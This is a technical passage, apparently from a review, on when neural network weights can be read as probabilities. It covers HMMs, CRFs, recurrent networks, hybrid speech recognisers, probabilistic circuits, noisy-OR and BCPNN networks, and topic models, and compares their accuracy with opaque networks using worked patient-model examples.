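| Declining patient recovers | 0.2 | 0.111 |
| Abnormal test if stable | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Abnormal test if declining | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| Declining in the second month, after a normal and then an abnormal test | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Probability of those two results | 0.150 | 0.195 |

Both columns describe valid HMMs with normalised tables. They give every history the same probability after any pair of tests, so a doctor could not choose between them by checking their diagnoses. But one puts the monthly risk of decline at 0.1 and the other at 0.182. Their predictions differ only in how often each pair of results occurs, as the last row shows. Likelihood training uses that information, but discriminative training does not, so it does not favour the original table even with unlimited data.

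The new table also depends on the number of tests. With three tests, the same scores give a risk of 0.267 for the first move and 0.182 for the second. Early in a very long series, the risk approaches 0.456. Azeraf and colleagues allow the HMM to have different probabilities at every step, so a CRF with one fixed set of scores may have no single transition table.

### From an HMM to a recurrent network

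An ordinary recurrent network departs further from probabilities than a CRF does, because its activations are not probabilities of states either. In *Bridging HMMs and RNNs through Architectural Transformations*, a paper accepted at a 2018 workshop on interpretability in speech and language, Jan Buys, Yonatan Bisk and Yejin Choi studied three differences between an HMM and such a network separately. These are whether the latent state depends directly on past observations, where the network applies its softmaxes, and whether it uses other nonlinear functions.

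In an HMM, a test result changes what we believe about a patient's state but not the patient's chance of moving to another state. A recurrent network feeds each observation into the calculation of the next state. If this is the only change, the transition entries can still be probabilities. The model might have one table for the month after a normal test, where a stable patient's risk of decline is 0.08, and another for the month after an abnormal test, where it is 0.15. But neither table describes the disease alone, since the difference could come from the treatment that doctors give after an abnormal test. To get the overall risk for stable patients, a reader has to average the two risks, weighted by how often stable patients get each result.

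Moving the softmax does more damage to the probabilistic interpretation. An HMM normalises each row of the transition table and then averages the rows, using the belief state as weights. A recurrent network can instead average the logits first and then apply the softmax. For a patient who is equally likely to be stable or declining, the HMM averages the chances of being stable next month, 0.9 and 0.2, and gets 0.55. The corresponding logits, 2.20 and −1.39, average to 0.405, which the softmax turns into 0.60. The two methods always agree when the present state is certain, but usually differ otherwise. The network's output still sums to one, but it no longer combines 0.9 and 0.2 as the chances under two possible present states. Soft attention makes the same change when it blends the source words before predicting.

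The remaining change replaces the softmax on the activations with a function such as the sigmoid or tanh. Sigmoid units could have values of 0.9 for "stable" and 0.8 for "declining" at the same time, and a tanh unit can be negative, so the activations no longer form a belief state. One could still treat each sigmoid unit as the probability of a separate feature, as Bittar and Garner do in their recurrent unit. But they derived the unit's weights from Bayes' theorem, and just adding a sigmoid to a network doesn't give its weights that meaning. With tanh and unrestricted weights, one can also reverse the signs of the weights into and out of a unit without changing any prediction, as in any opaque network.

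### Hybrid speech recognisers

Speech recognition has combined HMMs with discriminatively trained networks since the late 1980s. Bourlard and Wellekens, in *Links Between Markov Models and Multilayer Perceptrons*, considered a network that reads the present sound and the previous state and has one output for each possible next state. They proved that, at the optimum, each output equals the share of training cases in which that state was correct. Suppose that a certain sound follows a certain state 100 times and that state A is the right answer 80 times. If g is the output for A, its squared error over these cases is proportional to

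80(1 − g)² + 20g²

which is smallest at g = 0.8. Cross-entropy gives the same answer. The result comes from the loss, so it holds for any number of layers, but Bourlard and Wellekens note that a real network reaches this optimum only if it has enough weights and training doesn't get stuck. The output is then a true transition probability that depends on the sound, although the weights that produce it are opaque.

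In later recognisers, the network usually reads only the sound and outputs the probability of each state. An HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × P(sound) / P(state)

P(sound) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can leave it out when comparing paths. It divides each network output by the state's overall frequency and uses the result in place of an emission probability. Riis and Krogh describe an earlier recogniser of this kind.

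In the patient model, two-thirds of patients are stable in the long run and one-third are declining. Among patients with an abnormal test, 22% are stable and 78% are declining. Dividing each share by the state's overall frequency gives 0.33 for stable and 2.33 for declining. The second number can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. It means that an abnormal test is 2.33 times as common among declining patients as among all patients. The ratio of the two numbers is 7, the same as the ratio of the emission probabilities 0.7 and 0.1, so using them in place of the emission probabilities gives the same belief state. Azeraf and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that running an HMM's forward and backward recursions on such ratios always gives exactly the same probabilities for the states.

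The proof assumes that each ratio comes from a single observation. Speech networks usually take in a window of sound around each moment, and some take in the whole recording. Neighbouring outputs are therefore based on much of the same evidence, and multiplying them counts that evidence more than once. As a result, the ratios no longer correspond to the emission probabilities of an HMM in which each sound depends only on its own state.

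At the 2018 IRASL workshop, Ralf Schlüter described hybrids of deep networks and HMMs as the state of the art on many speech tasks. But he also saw a gradual move towards end-to-end systems, in which a single network does more of the work, including aligning sounds and words in time. In *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM with Label and Transition Probabilities* (2023), one network computes the probability of each label from the whole recording, but the system still learns explicit probabilities of moving on to the next segment.

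The paper compares the learned probabilities with guesses based on how long speech sounds and silences usually last:

| | Guessed chance of moving on | Learned chance | Average duration implied by the learned chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.33 | 0.41 | 2.4 steps |
| Silence | 0.025 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |

The paper calls the learned values close to the guesses. That is fair for speech, but for silence the guess implies an average of 40 steps, about nine times the average implied by the learned value. Learning these probabilities did not help the system recognise words. The share of wrong words rose from 13.8% to 14.0% on recorded telephone conversations and from 8.8% to 12.9% on audiobooks. The timing error for speech sounds fell from 7.1 to 4.7 on the audiobooks but rose from 4.7 to 5.0 on the telephone conversations.

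The model learns the value 0.22 for leaving silence by maximising the probability of the correct labels, not of the recording, and the network that supplies those labels can use the whole recording to work out the timing. The value is therefore not simply the chance that a silence ends at the next step. The training formula also raises the label and transition probabilities to the power 0.3, which changes the values for leaving and staying in silence from 0.22 and 0.78 to 0.63 and 0.93. These sum to 1.56, so the model stores normalised probabilities but trains with scores that are not normalised. When the researchers used the probabilities unchanged, training did not converge.

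## Which networks outside sequence modelling have probabilities as weights?

An HMM sums over hidden alternatives, weighting each by its probability. The same calculation works for data with no time order, because the alternatives don't have to be states at successive moments. Probabilistic circuits are networks built from this calculation. In other families of networks, a weight may be the probability that a cause produces its effect, or the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

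### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit takes a set of observations and computes their joint probability. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, builds it from three kinds of node:

- A leaf node holds a probability distribution over one variable, or a few, and outputs the probability of the observed value.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
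- A sum node adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight that is zero or more.

Suppose that a patient comes for a single visit and has a test and a scan, each of which is either normal or abnormal. A small circuit for these two variables has four leaves, two product nodes and one sum node:

| | Stable | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the sum node | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Test leaf (normal, abnormal) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
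| Scan leaf (normal, abnormal) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.6 |

If both results are abnormal, the product node for stable patients outputs 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the one for declining patients outputs 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The sum node then outputs 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.088. The other three pairs of results have probabilities of 0.708, 0.132 and 0.072, so the four probabilities sum to one.

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the probabilities of a hidden choice between "stable" and "declining". The circuit represents the same distribution as making that choice, then drawing a test result and a scan from the leaves for the chosen condition. The test and the scan are independent within each condition but not overall. An abnormal test has a probability of 0.22 and an abnormal scan 0.16, so if they were independent, both would occur in 3.5% of patients instead of 8.8%.

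Two conditions on the structure guarantee this reading is valid, and both concern a node's scope, the set of variables its output depends on. A circuit is smooth if all the inputs to each sum node have the same scope, and decomposable if the inputs to each product node share no variables. If the leaves are proper distributions and each sum node's weights add up to one, every node in such a circuit is a probability distribution over its scope. Peharz proves this by working upwards from the leaves. A product node multiplies distributions over separate variables, so its total is the product of their totals, which is 1. A sum node averages distributions over the same variables, so its total is the sum of its weights, which is also 1.

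If a circuit breaks either condition, its outputs can fail to sum to 1. Multiplying the two test leaves together breaks decomposability and gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for a normal test and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for an abnormal one, a total of only 0.34. Averaging a test leaf with a scan leaf breaks smoothness and makes the outputs for the four pairs of results sum to 2. Decomposability is the more restrictive condition, and Peharz regards smoothness as a bit cosmetic because any non-smooth circuit that represents a valid distribution can be made smooth.

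In return, the circuit can answer questions about any subset of its variables exactly. To find the probability of an abnormal scan when nobody has done the test, set both test leaves to 1 and run the circuit as usual:

0.8 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.16

This equals 0.072 + 0.088, the sum over both possible test results. The shortcut works because summing over the test results at a product node affects only the input that contains the test, and the values in a test leaf add up to 1. If 50 two-valued variables were missing, listing every case would take about a quadrillion terms, but the circuit would still need only one pass, which takes time proportional to the number of connections. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) singles out this kind of exact calculation as what separates circuits from other deep generative models. An ordinary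 classifier trained to predict the patient's condition from the test and the scan could not use the same weights to predict the scan from the test.

Conditioning on an observation gives another circuit with the same structure and new weights. After an abnormal scan, the weight for "stable" falls from 0.8 to 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25, and the weight for "declining" rises to 0.75. These two weights are the belief state about the patient, and the new circuit gives an abnormal test a probability of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.55.

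### What the weights mean in larger circuits

In a deeper circuit, a sum node may apply only after certain choices higher up. Suppose the circuit first picks "stable" or "declining", and only for declining patients picks a fast or slow form of the disease, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The 0.6 is then the probability of the fast form given that the patient is declining. Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, pointed out that the earlier account of these hidden choices was incomplete, because it gave no probability for the form of the disease in a stable patient. They added a "twin" sum node to cover this case. Its weights can be any probabilities, since the choice does not affect a stable patient's results, and the distribution of the observations stays the same. They then proved that each original weight is the probability of a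 choice, given that the choices above lead to that node.

The proof also gave a correct EM algorithm for circuits. As in Baum-Welch, a branch's new weight is the expected number of times the circuit takes that branch, divided by the expected number of times it reaches the node. Peharz and colleagues note that an update rule in earlier work would have left the weights unchanged.

A single sweep from the leaves upwards can normalise a trained circuit whose weights don't sum to one, without changing its distribution or structure. At each node, the sweep divides the weights by their total and passes that total on to the nodes above. The result is more reliable than an HMM recovered from a CRF, because a circuit's weights also determine how often each observation occurs.

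How much a reader learns from a weight also depends on what the choice represents. *Sum-product networks* (2020), a survey, shows that some sum nodes stand for observed variables, such as a patient's sex. Their weights are the probabilities of the variable's values, which anybody can compare with the records. Other choices get their meaning from the way the circuit was built. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) describes LearnSPN, an algorithm that builds a circuit by repeatedly dividing a table of data. When some columns appear independent of the others, LearnSPN separates them with a product node. Otherwise, it groups similar records under a sum node, whose weights are the fractions of records in each group. A weight of 0.3 then refers to an identifiable 30% of the records at that node.

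Many recent circuits instead use large, randomly generated structures and learn the weights by gradient descent or EM. Their weights are still probabilities of hidden choices, but nobody has defined the choices, and Sidheekh and Natarajan list learning useful representations from them as an open problem. The number of choices can also be huge. A layer that connects each of 10,000 nodes to 10,000 others has 100 million weights. Zhang and colleagues replace such a layer with two sparser ones, which would need about 2 million weights here, and each original choice becomes two successive ones.

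### An HMM as a circuit

*Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2025) describes circuits as an extension of several older models, including HMMs. To turn the circuit for a single visit into the two-month patient model, replace each scan leaf with a sum node for the second month. The sum node under "stable" has the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the one under "declining" has 0.2 and 0.8, which are the rows of the transition table. Both draw on the same two leaves for the second test. For a normal test followed by an abnormal one, the circuit computes:

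| | Stable in the first month | Declining in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Sum node for the second month | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 |
| Product with the first test leaf | 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144 | 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.174 |

The top sum node uses the initial probabilities as weights and gives 0.8 × 0.144 + 0.2 × 0.174 = 0.150, the same likelihood as the forward recursion. This circuit works back from the last month to the first, so its intermediate values, 0.16 and 0.58, match those of Baum-Welch's backward pass. Each further month adds one sum layer and one product layer. Grivas and colleagues use the same arrangement for their HMMs over the next few bytes. Because the nodes share their inputs, the circuit grows only in proportion to the number of months.

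The rule for missing variables also applies here. If the patient missed the first test, setting that test's leaves to 1 gives 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.244, the exact probability that the second test is abnormal.

### Letting the weights depend on other variables

In *Probabilistic Neural Circuits*, Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) orders the variables and uses a neural network to compute the weights of a sum node from earlier variables. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, so each is still the probability of a choice, given the earlier observations. If the weights don't depend on those observations, the result is an ordinary probabilistic circuit.

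However, only some questions still have exact answers that can be computed quickly. Suppose the test comes before the scan, and the scan's sum node has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after a normal test and 0.3 and 0.7 after an abnormal one. The probability of a test result on its own is still easy to compute, because the scan's part of the circuit sums to one whichever weights apply. Computing the probability of a scan result on its own now requires a separate run for each test result. With 20 earlier two-valued variables, it could take about a million runs. In general, one can sum out a group of variables quickly only if none of the remaining variables depends on them. On images, the circuit could give the exact probability of the top half alone, but not of the bottom half alone.

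The networks improved the fit. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the probabilistic neural circuit needed 0.87 bits to encode each pixel, while an ordinary circuit with the same underlying structure needed 1.32. Most of the gain seems to come from the neural networks, since an earlier design that can be used for the same queries, and that computed its weights from the same neighbours by a fixed formula, needed 1.20. The neural circuit was less accurate at classifying the digits than two other kinds of circuit, scoring 98.0% against their 98.3% and 99.4%. It had classified every training image correctly, and Zuidberg Dos Martires suspects that it overfitted.

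A circuit can still answer every question if the extra information comes from outside it. For example, a network could set the weights from a patient's age. Once the age is known, the weights are fixed numbers, and the circuit can answer every question about the test and the scan. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe a design of this kind by Xiaoting Shao and colleagues. But recomputing every parameter for each input takes a lot of computation when the leaves cover a large vocabulary. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids this by multiplying a circuit's distribution by a neural network's separate predictions for each word. The circuit supplies the dependence between words, and the network doesn't have to produce the circuit's weights.

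### Noisy-OR networks

In a noisy-OR network, each weight belongs to one possible cause of an event and gives the chance that this cause alone would produce it. If xᵢ is 1 when cause i is present and 0 when it is absent, then

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − w₁)^x₁ × (1 − w₂)^x₂ × … × (1 − wₙ)^xₙ

The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, and the model assumes they fail independently. Suppose that flu causes a fever with probability 0.8 and a bacterial infection does so with probability 0.5. A patient with both has a fever with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The weights 0.8 and 0.5 don't need to sum to one, because they aren't the probabilities of alternative outcomes. The alternative to flu causing a fever is flu not causing one, which has probability 0.2.

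Replacing each weight with vᵢ = −log(1 − wᵢ) turns the formula into an ordinary neural unit, a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinear function:

P(effect) = 1 − exp(−(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ))

For flu and the infection, the v's are 1.61 and 0.69. They add up to 2.30, and 1 − exp(−2.30) is again 0.9. Training can adjust the v's as long as they stay at or above zero, and they can be turned back into probabilities at any time.

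A noisy-OR unit also reproduces a pattern of everyday reasoning called explaining away. Peharz gives the example of a doctoral student whose experiments go badly, either because the theory is flawed or because the code has a bug. Finding a bug makes a flawed theory less likely. In the fever example, suppose flu and the infection each affect one patient in ten, independently. A fever raises the probability of flu from 0.1 to 0.64. If the doctor then finds the infection, the probability of flu falls to 0.17, because the infection already explains the fever.

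The meaning of the weights depends on causes acting separately. If two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together, both weights should be 0, so the formula gives no danger for the combination. A noisy-OR unit also cannot represent a cause that prevents the effect. Reasoning from effects back to causes can be slow, because n possible causes have 2ⁿ combinations and most noisy-OR networks lack the structure that makes a probabilistic circuit fast.

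### Bayesian confidence propagation networks

The weights in a Bayesian confidence propagation neural network (BCPNN) compare how often two events occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If unit i is active with probability pᵢ, unit j with probability pⱼ, and both together with probability pᵢⱼ, the weight between them and the bias of unit j are

wᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ))

bⱼ = log pⱼ

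The rule follows from naive Bayes, a method of classification that treats the observations as independent once the class is known. For a class j and observations 1 to n, naive Bayes gives

P(j | observations) ∝ P(j) × P(1 | j) × … × P(n | j)

Each factor P(i | j) equals pᵢⱼ / pⱼ. Dividing it by pᵢ gives pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ) and doesn't change the comparison between classes, because pᵢ is the same for all of them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the bias and one weight for each observation. A softmax then converts the classes' sums into probabilities.

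In the example of the patient with a test and a scan, the probability of an abnormal test and decline occurring together is 0.14. If the two were independent, it would be 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.044. The actual probability is 3.2 times as high, so the weight from an abnormal test to decline is log 3.2 = 1.16. The weight from an abnormal scan to decline is 1.32. Adding both weights to the bias of −1.61 gives 0.87 for "declining", and the same steps give −2.17 for "stable". Applying the softmax to these two values gives a 0.95 probability of decline, the same as the circuit. Hybrid speech recognisers use the same ratio as the one inside the logarithm in place of an emission probability.

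A weight of zero means that two events are unrelated, and a negative weight means that they coincide less often than they would by chance. Unlike the weights in an opaque network, each one can be checked by counting. The network in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman, 2024) also learns by a form of counting. It keeps running averages of pᵢ, pⱼ and pᵢⱼ and computes the weights from them, without backpropagation. It also uses the weights to decide which connections to keep. Averaging the weights between two groups of units, in proportion to how often each pair is active together, gives their mutual information, which measures how much one group reveals about the other. The network replaces its least informative connections with more informative ones. After it had learned from MNIST images without labels, a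 simple classifier reading its hidden units was 98.6% accurate, against 96.3% when the connections were random. The hidden units have no given names, so their weights measure associations with unidentified features.

*Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rules for storing patterns in a network that recalls them from distorted copies. With a tenth of each pattern scrambled, the BCPNN rule stored 0.52 bits per weight, close to the best result of 0.54, from another rule derived from Bayes' theorem. The plain Hebbian rule, whose weights are themselves probabilities (pᵢⱼ, the probability that both units are active), stored the least, at 0.16 bits per weight. Lansner and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian rules did better partly because adding logarithms multiplies the evidence, and partly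 because they include a bias for how often each unit is active.

The BCPNN rule did less well on correlated data in a harder task, where the network received only distorted versions of some prototypes and had to recover the originals. With random prototypes, the two Bayesian rules recovered the most, but when the parts of each pattern were strongly correlated, a rule designed for such data recovered more. Correlated parts violate the independence assumption of naive Bayes. The weight between two units still correctly describes how often they coincide, but adding several weights can count the same evidence more than once.

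### Neural topic models

A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents. In the standard one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Every document has its own proportions of topics. To produce each word, the model picks a topic according to these proportions and then picks a word from that topic. If θₖ is the proportion of topic k and βₖ(w) is its probability for word w, then

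P(w) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + …

This is the calculation of a sum node. A β of 0.02 means that the topic produces that word 2% of the time.

Akash Srivastava and Charles Sutton (2017), in *Autoencoding Variational Inference for Topic Models*, dropped the requirement that each topic be a distribution. In their model, ProdLDA, a topic is a list of unrestricted numbers, and

P(w) ∝ exp(θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + …)

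The model blends the topics' logits first and applies the softmax afterwards, the same change that separates soft attention and recurrent networks from their probabilistic counterparts. A document that is half medical and half legal shows the difference, with a vocabulary of three words:

| | Medical topic | Legal topic | LDA | ProdLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
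| court | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| malpractice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Unlike LDA, ProdLDA can give "malpractice" a higher probability than either topic does, because it is the only word that suits both. But ProdLDA doesn't draw each word from a single topic, so its weights lose the meaning that this hidden choice gives them in LDA. A softmax over one topic's weights still gives a distribution, but only for a document entirely about that topic.

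Srivastava and Sutton nevertheless found ProdLDA's topics more coherent. They used an automatic score based on how much more often a topic's top words occur together than they would by chance. The score is a rescaled form of the log ratio in a BCPNN. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 50 topics, ProdLDA scored 0.24, while LDA scored 0.11 with the same training method and 0.17 with a slower classical one. The comparison with 0.11 is more informative, because those two models differ mainly in whether the topics are normalised.

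This suggests that normalised weights aren't always easier to read. People usually interpret a topic by its ten or so highest-ranked words, and a softmax doesn't change their order. Normalisation gives each number a definite meaning, but it doesn't ensure that the top words make sense together.

Later evaluations weaken the case that ProdLDA's topics are better for human readers. Alexander Hoyle and colleagues found in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) that automatic scores could favour one model when human judges did not. Hoyle and colleagues then found in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) that classical LDA gave topics that were more stable than those of several neural models and matched human categories better. These studies compared whole systems, which differ in much more than normalisation, so they don't show that restoring the constraint would improve ProdLDA.

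## How much accuracy does the structure cost?

A network whose weights must be probabilities cannot learn many of the functions that an opaque network could, so it should predict less well. Researchers have tested this by training both kinds of network on the same data. The gap in performance ranges from almost nothing, on simulated sequences and students' answers, to a more than fourfold difference in perplexity on ordinary text.

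### Data that an HMM produced

Chen and colleagues compared Belief Net with two small transformers on their simulated data from HMMs with 64 latent states. One transformer had a single layer and the other had four. All three networks learned to predict the next symbol, with the same loss and over 2,000 updates. Chen and colleagues ran the comparison once with 128 symbols and once with 32, so that there were more states than symbols:

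| | Loss, 128 symbols | Weights | Loss, 32 symbols | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tables | 1.368 | | 0.737 | |
| One-layer transformer | 1.458 | 73,920 | 0.829 | 51,392 |
| Four-layer transformer | 1.475 | 221,760 | 0.810 | 199,232 |
| Belief Net | 1.569 | 12,352 | 0.830 | 6,208 |
| Baum-Welch | 1.951 | 12,352 | 1.216 | 6,208 |

With 128 symbols, the one-layer transformer had six times as many weights as Belief Net and a loss 0.11 lower, which means it gave about 12% more probability, on average, to the symbols that occurred. Belief Net can represent the true tables, and with them it would have beaten both the one-layer and four-layer transformers, so its structure can't explain this gap. Its training didn't find those tables, much as Baum-Welch can stop at a poor local optimum. With 32 symbols, Belief Net matched the one-layer transformer using an eighth as many weights, though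 the four-layer transformer did slightly better.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of states, and set the width of the transformers (the length of the list of activations at each position) to the same number. The data came from the HMM with 64 states and 128 symbols:

| States or width | Belief Net | One-layer transformer | Four-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.937 | 1.711 | 1.628 |
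| 32 | 2.332 | 1.529 | 1.523 |
| 64 | 1.569 | 1.458 | 1.475 |
| 128 | 1.384 | 1.475 | 1.433 |
| 256 | 1.381 | 1.435 | 1.399 |

With 128 states, twice as many as it needed, Belief Net came within 0.016 of the true tables and beat both transformers. It had about 33,000 weights, less than half as many as the one-layer transformer of width 64. Surplus states evidently make good tables easier to find, but they also make the tables harder to interpret, because several learned states may be copies of one real state.

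With only 16 states, Belief Net did far worse than either transformer. A belief state over 16 states can't keep track of a process with 64, so most of that gap probably comes from the structure itself. A transformer of width 16 has more information available, because it can use all the earlier symbols instead of one short summary of them.

The structure also slowed training. With 128 symbols, Belief Net took 20 minutes to train, while the one-layer transformer took two and a half. The forward recursion has to process a sequence one step at a time, but a transformer can process all the positions at once during training.

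### HMMs that transformers fail to learn

Transformers do much worse on some other HMMs. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compares transformers of one to seven layers with a single-layer recurrent network, all trained on sequences of 120 steps. The networks predicted the next observation in some tasks and the belief state in others. The recurrent network learned faster in every task the paper plots, and its final error was at least as low as any transformer's.

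The transformers did worse when the relevant evidence lay further back. In an HMM with randomly chosen tables, the last few observations almost determine the belief state, so a transformer with a small, fixed number of layers could handle sequences of any length up to 120.

In the harder models, the present state depends on every symbol since the start. Suppose a system has four states. The symbol "a" moves it round the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, and "b" moves it round the cycle 1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 1. Starting from state 1, "ab" leads to state 4 and "ba" leads to state 3. To know the state after 30 symbols, a network has to account for all 30 moves in the right order. A recurrent network can apply one move at each step. A transformer doesn't carry a state from step to step, but it can combine the moves into pairs in its first layer, the pairs into fours in its second, and so on. Hu and colleagues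 prove that for HMMs with deterministic transitions, about log₂ T layers are enough for T steps. In most of these tasks, the sequence length their trained transformers could handle grew with depth at least as fast as this doubling predicts.

None of the transformers learned the hardest model, even on short sequences, while the recurrent network learned this model too. The model moves round its cycles in the same way, but reveals its state only occasionally. The symbols in between are random, so at most positions a network can learn nothing from trying to predict the next one.

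Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that four layers did no better than one, whether the influence of the HMM's starting state faded quickly or slowly. The difference may come from the emissions. In Chen and colleagues' data, every symbol is direct evidence about the present state, while in the cyclic models of Hu and colleagues a symbol shows only how the state has changed.

Hu and colleagues' comparison shows that updating a state step by step, as the forward recursion also does, can be an advantage. When they made their transformers more recurrent by feeding the output back in as input every 8 or 12 steps, two shallow ones learned 60-step sequences that had been too long for them before, though training was slower. Both networks in the comparison are opaque, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by making the weights probabilities.

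### From 64 states to 32,768

The loss of accuracy is larger on text, which doesn't come from an HMM. Chen and colleagues trained the same models to predict the Federalist Papers one character at a time, with 82 possible characters. Belief Net, with 64 states, had a perplexity of 7.4, better than Baum-Welch's 9.8, but the one-layer transformer reached 4.4 and the four-layer one 3.9. The four-layer transformer gave the characters that occurred nearly twice as much probability, on average, as Belief Net did. But an HMM with 64 states is very small, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from probabilistic weights and how much from having too few states.

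Chiu and Rush tested how far more states could close the gap, this time predicting whole words. Their main model has 32,768 states. The table gives its perplexity on validation text from the Penn Treebank and from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 2 million training words:

| | Weights (Penn Treebank) | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM with 900 states | 10 million | 284.6 | |
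| Neural network that reads the last four words | 2.9 million | 159.9 | 210.9 |
| Relaxed HMM | 10 million | 142.3 | |
| HMM with 32,768 states | 11.4 million | 125.0 | 166.6 |
| Small LSTM | 3.6 million | 93.6 | 124.5 |
| Best LSTM | 24 million | 60.0 | 68.6 |

The 900-state HMM and the relaxed HMM come from Buys, Bisk and Choi's work on turning an HMM into a recurrent network. Their relaxed model predicted much better than their HMM because it dropped the HMM's assumptions. Chiu and Rush kept those assumptions but added states, and their model predicted better than both.

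The best LSTM still gave about twice as much probability as the large HMM to the words that occurred. The small LSTM is a fairer comparison because it needs about as much computation per word as the HMM. It had a third as many weights, and its perplexity was a quarter lower on both collections. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the table understates the gap to current language models.

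Such a large HMM would normally be impractical to train, because its transition table has more than a billion entries. Chiu and Rush avoided most of them with blocked emissions, their rule that only one group of states can emit each word. They sorted the vocabulary into 128 sets, using an older method that groups words by the words that tend to appear near them, and assigned each set to one group of 256 states.

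Suppose there are only four states, and that states 1 and 2 can emit "doctor" and "nurse" while states 3 and 4 can emit "court" and "judge". After "doctor", the system must be in state 1 or 2. If the next word is "court", it must have moved to state 3 or 4. Only four of the sixteen transitions are possible, and the recursion can skip the rest without any error. In the large model, the recursion goes from 256 possible states to another 256, so it needs 65,536 transitions for each word.

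The likelihood is exact, but the restricted model can represent less than a full HMM. In the small example, no state can emit both "doctor" and "court", so no state can stand for all singular nouns. If a word has several meanings, the states for all of them must come from the same group.

Chiu and Rush also left out a random half of the states in each group while training on each batch of text. This left a quarter of the transitions and made training about four times faster. It also reduced overfitting: in their 16,384-state model, perplexity rose from 88 to 115 on training text but fell from 157 to 134 on validation text.

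Chiu and Rush found that perplexity on the Penn Treebank kept falling up to 65,536 states, the largest number they tried. The gains shrank as the model grew, and they conclude that their approach may not extend well to much larger numbers of states.

### Half a million states

Zhang and colleagues reached 524,288 states by restricting the transition table to Monarch matrices, which replace one large table with two sparser ones.

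To see how this works, suppose that each latent state combines one of 512 conditions with one of 512 treatments, which makes 262,144 states. A full transition table would have 69 billion entries. A Monarch version splits each transition into two choices:

1. Choose next month's treatment, given this month's condition and treatment.
2. Choose next month's condition, given this month's condition and next month's treatment.

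Each choice needs a table with 262,144 rows and 512 columns, so the two tables together have 268 million entries. The probability of a transition is the product of the probabilities of its two choices, and the probabilities of all transitions from a state still sum to one. The model can no longer represent every possible transition table, because this month's treatment can affect next month's condition only through next month's treatment. In the real models, training determines what the two parts of a state represent, and the parts have no names like "treatment" and "condition".

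With this many states, Zhang and colleagues estimate that training would take 65 gigabytes of memory with the Monarch tables and 288 with a full table. They trained the models with a version of EM that updates the probabilities after each small batch. Starting values mattered here too, and they got better results by training several small HMMs and multiplying them together to initialise the large one than by starting at random.

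They tested the models on Text8, which uses only the 26 letters and the space, and on the One Billion Word benchmark, which they divided into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. The score for Text8 is in bits per character, the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. For comparison, they quote published results for diffusion models, opaque networks that generate text by starting from noise and correcting it over many steps:

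| | Text8 (bits per character) | One Billion Word (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| HMM with a full transition table | 1.69 | 320.8 |
| Monarch HMM | 1.57 | 190.3 |
| D3PM, a diffusion model | at most 1.61 | at most 137.9 |
| SEDD, a later diffusion model | at most 1.47 | at most 40.2 |

The figures for the diffusion models are upper limits because their exact likelihood, unlike an HMM's, is too hard to compute.

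On Text8, the Monarch HMM was only 0.10 bits per character behind the best diffusion model, which means the diffusion model gave each character about 7% more probability. On the One Billion Word benchmark, the same kind of diffusion model gave each token almost five times as much probability as the Monarch HMM did. The gap is probably smaller on Text8 because the next letter often follows from the few letters before it, and half a million states can store many such patterns. The next word depends more on the subject and grammar of the whole sentence.

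The comparison leaves out ordinary transformer language models, which generate text one token at a time, so it doesn't show how far the Monarch HMM's accuracy is from theirs. The Monarch HMM was much faster than D3PM, generating 256 characters in 0.017 seconds compared with 3.6 seconds.

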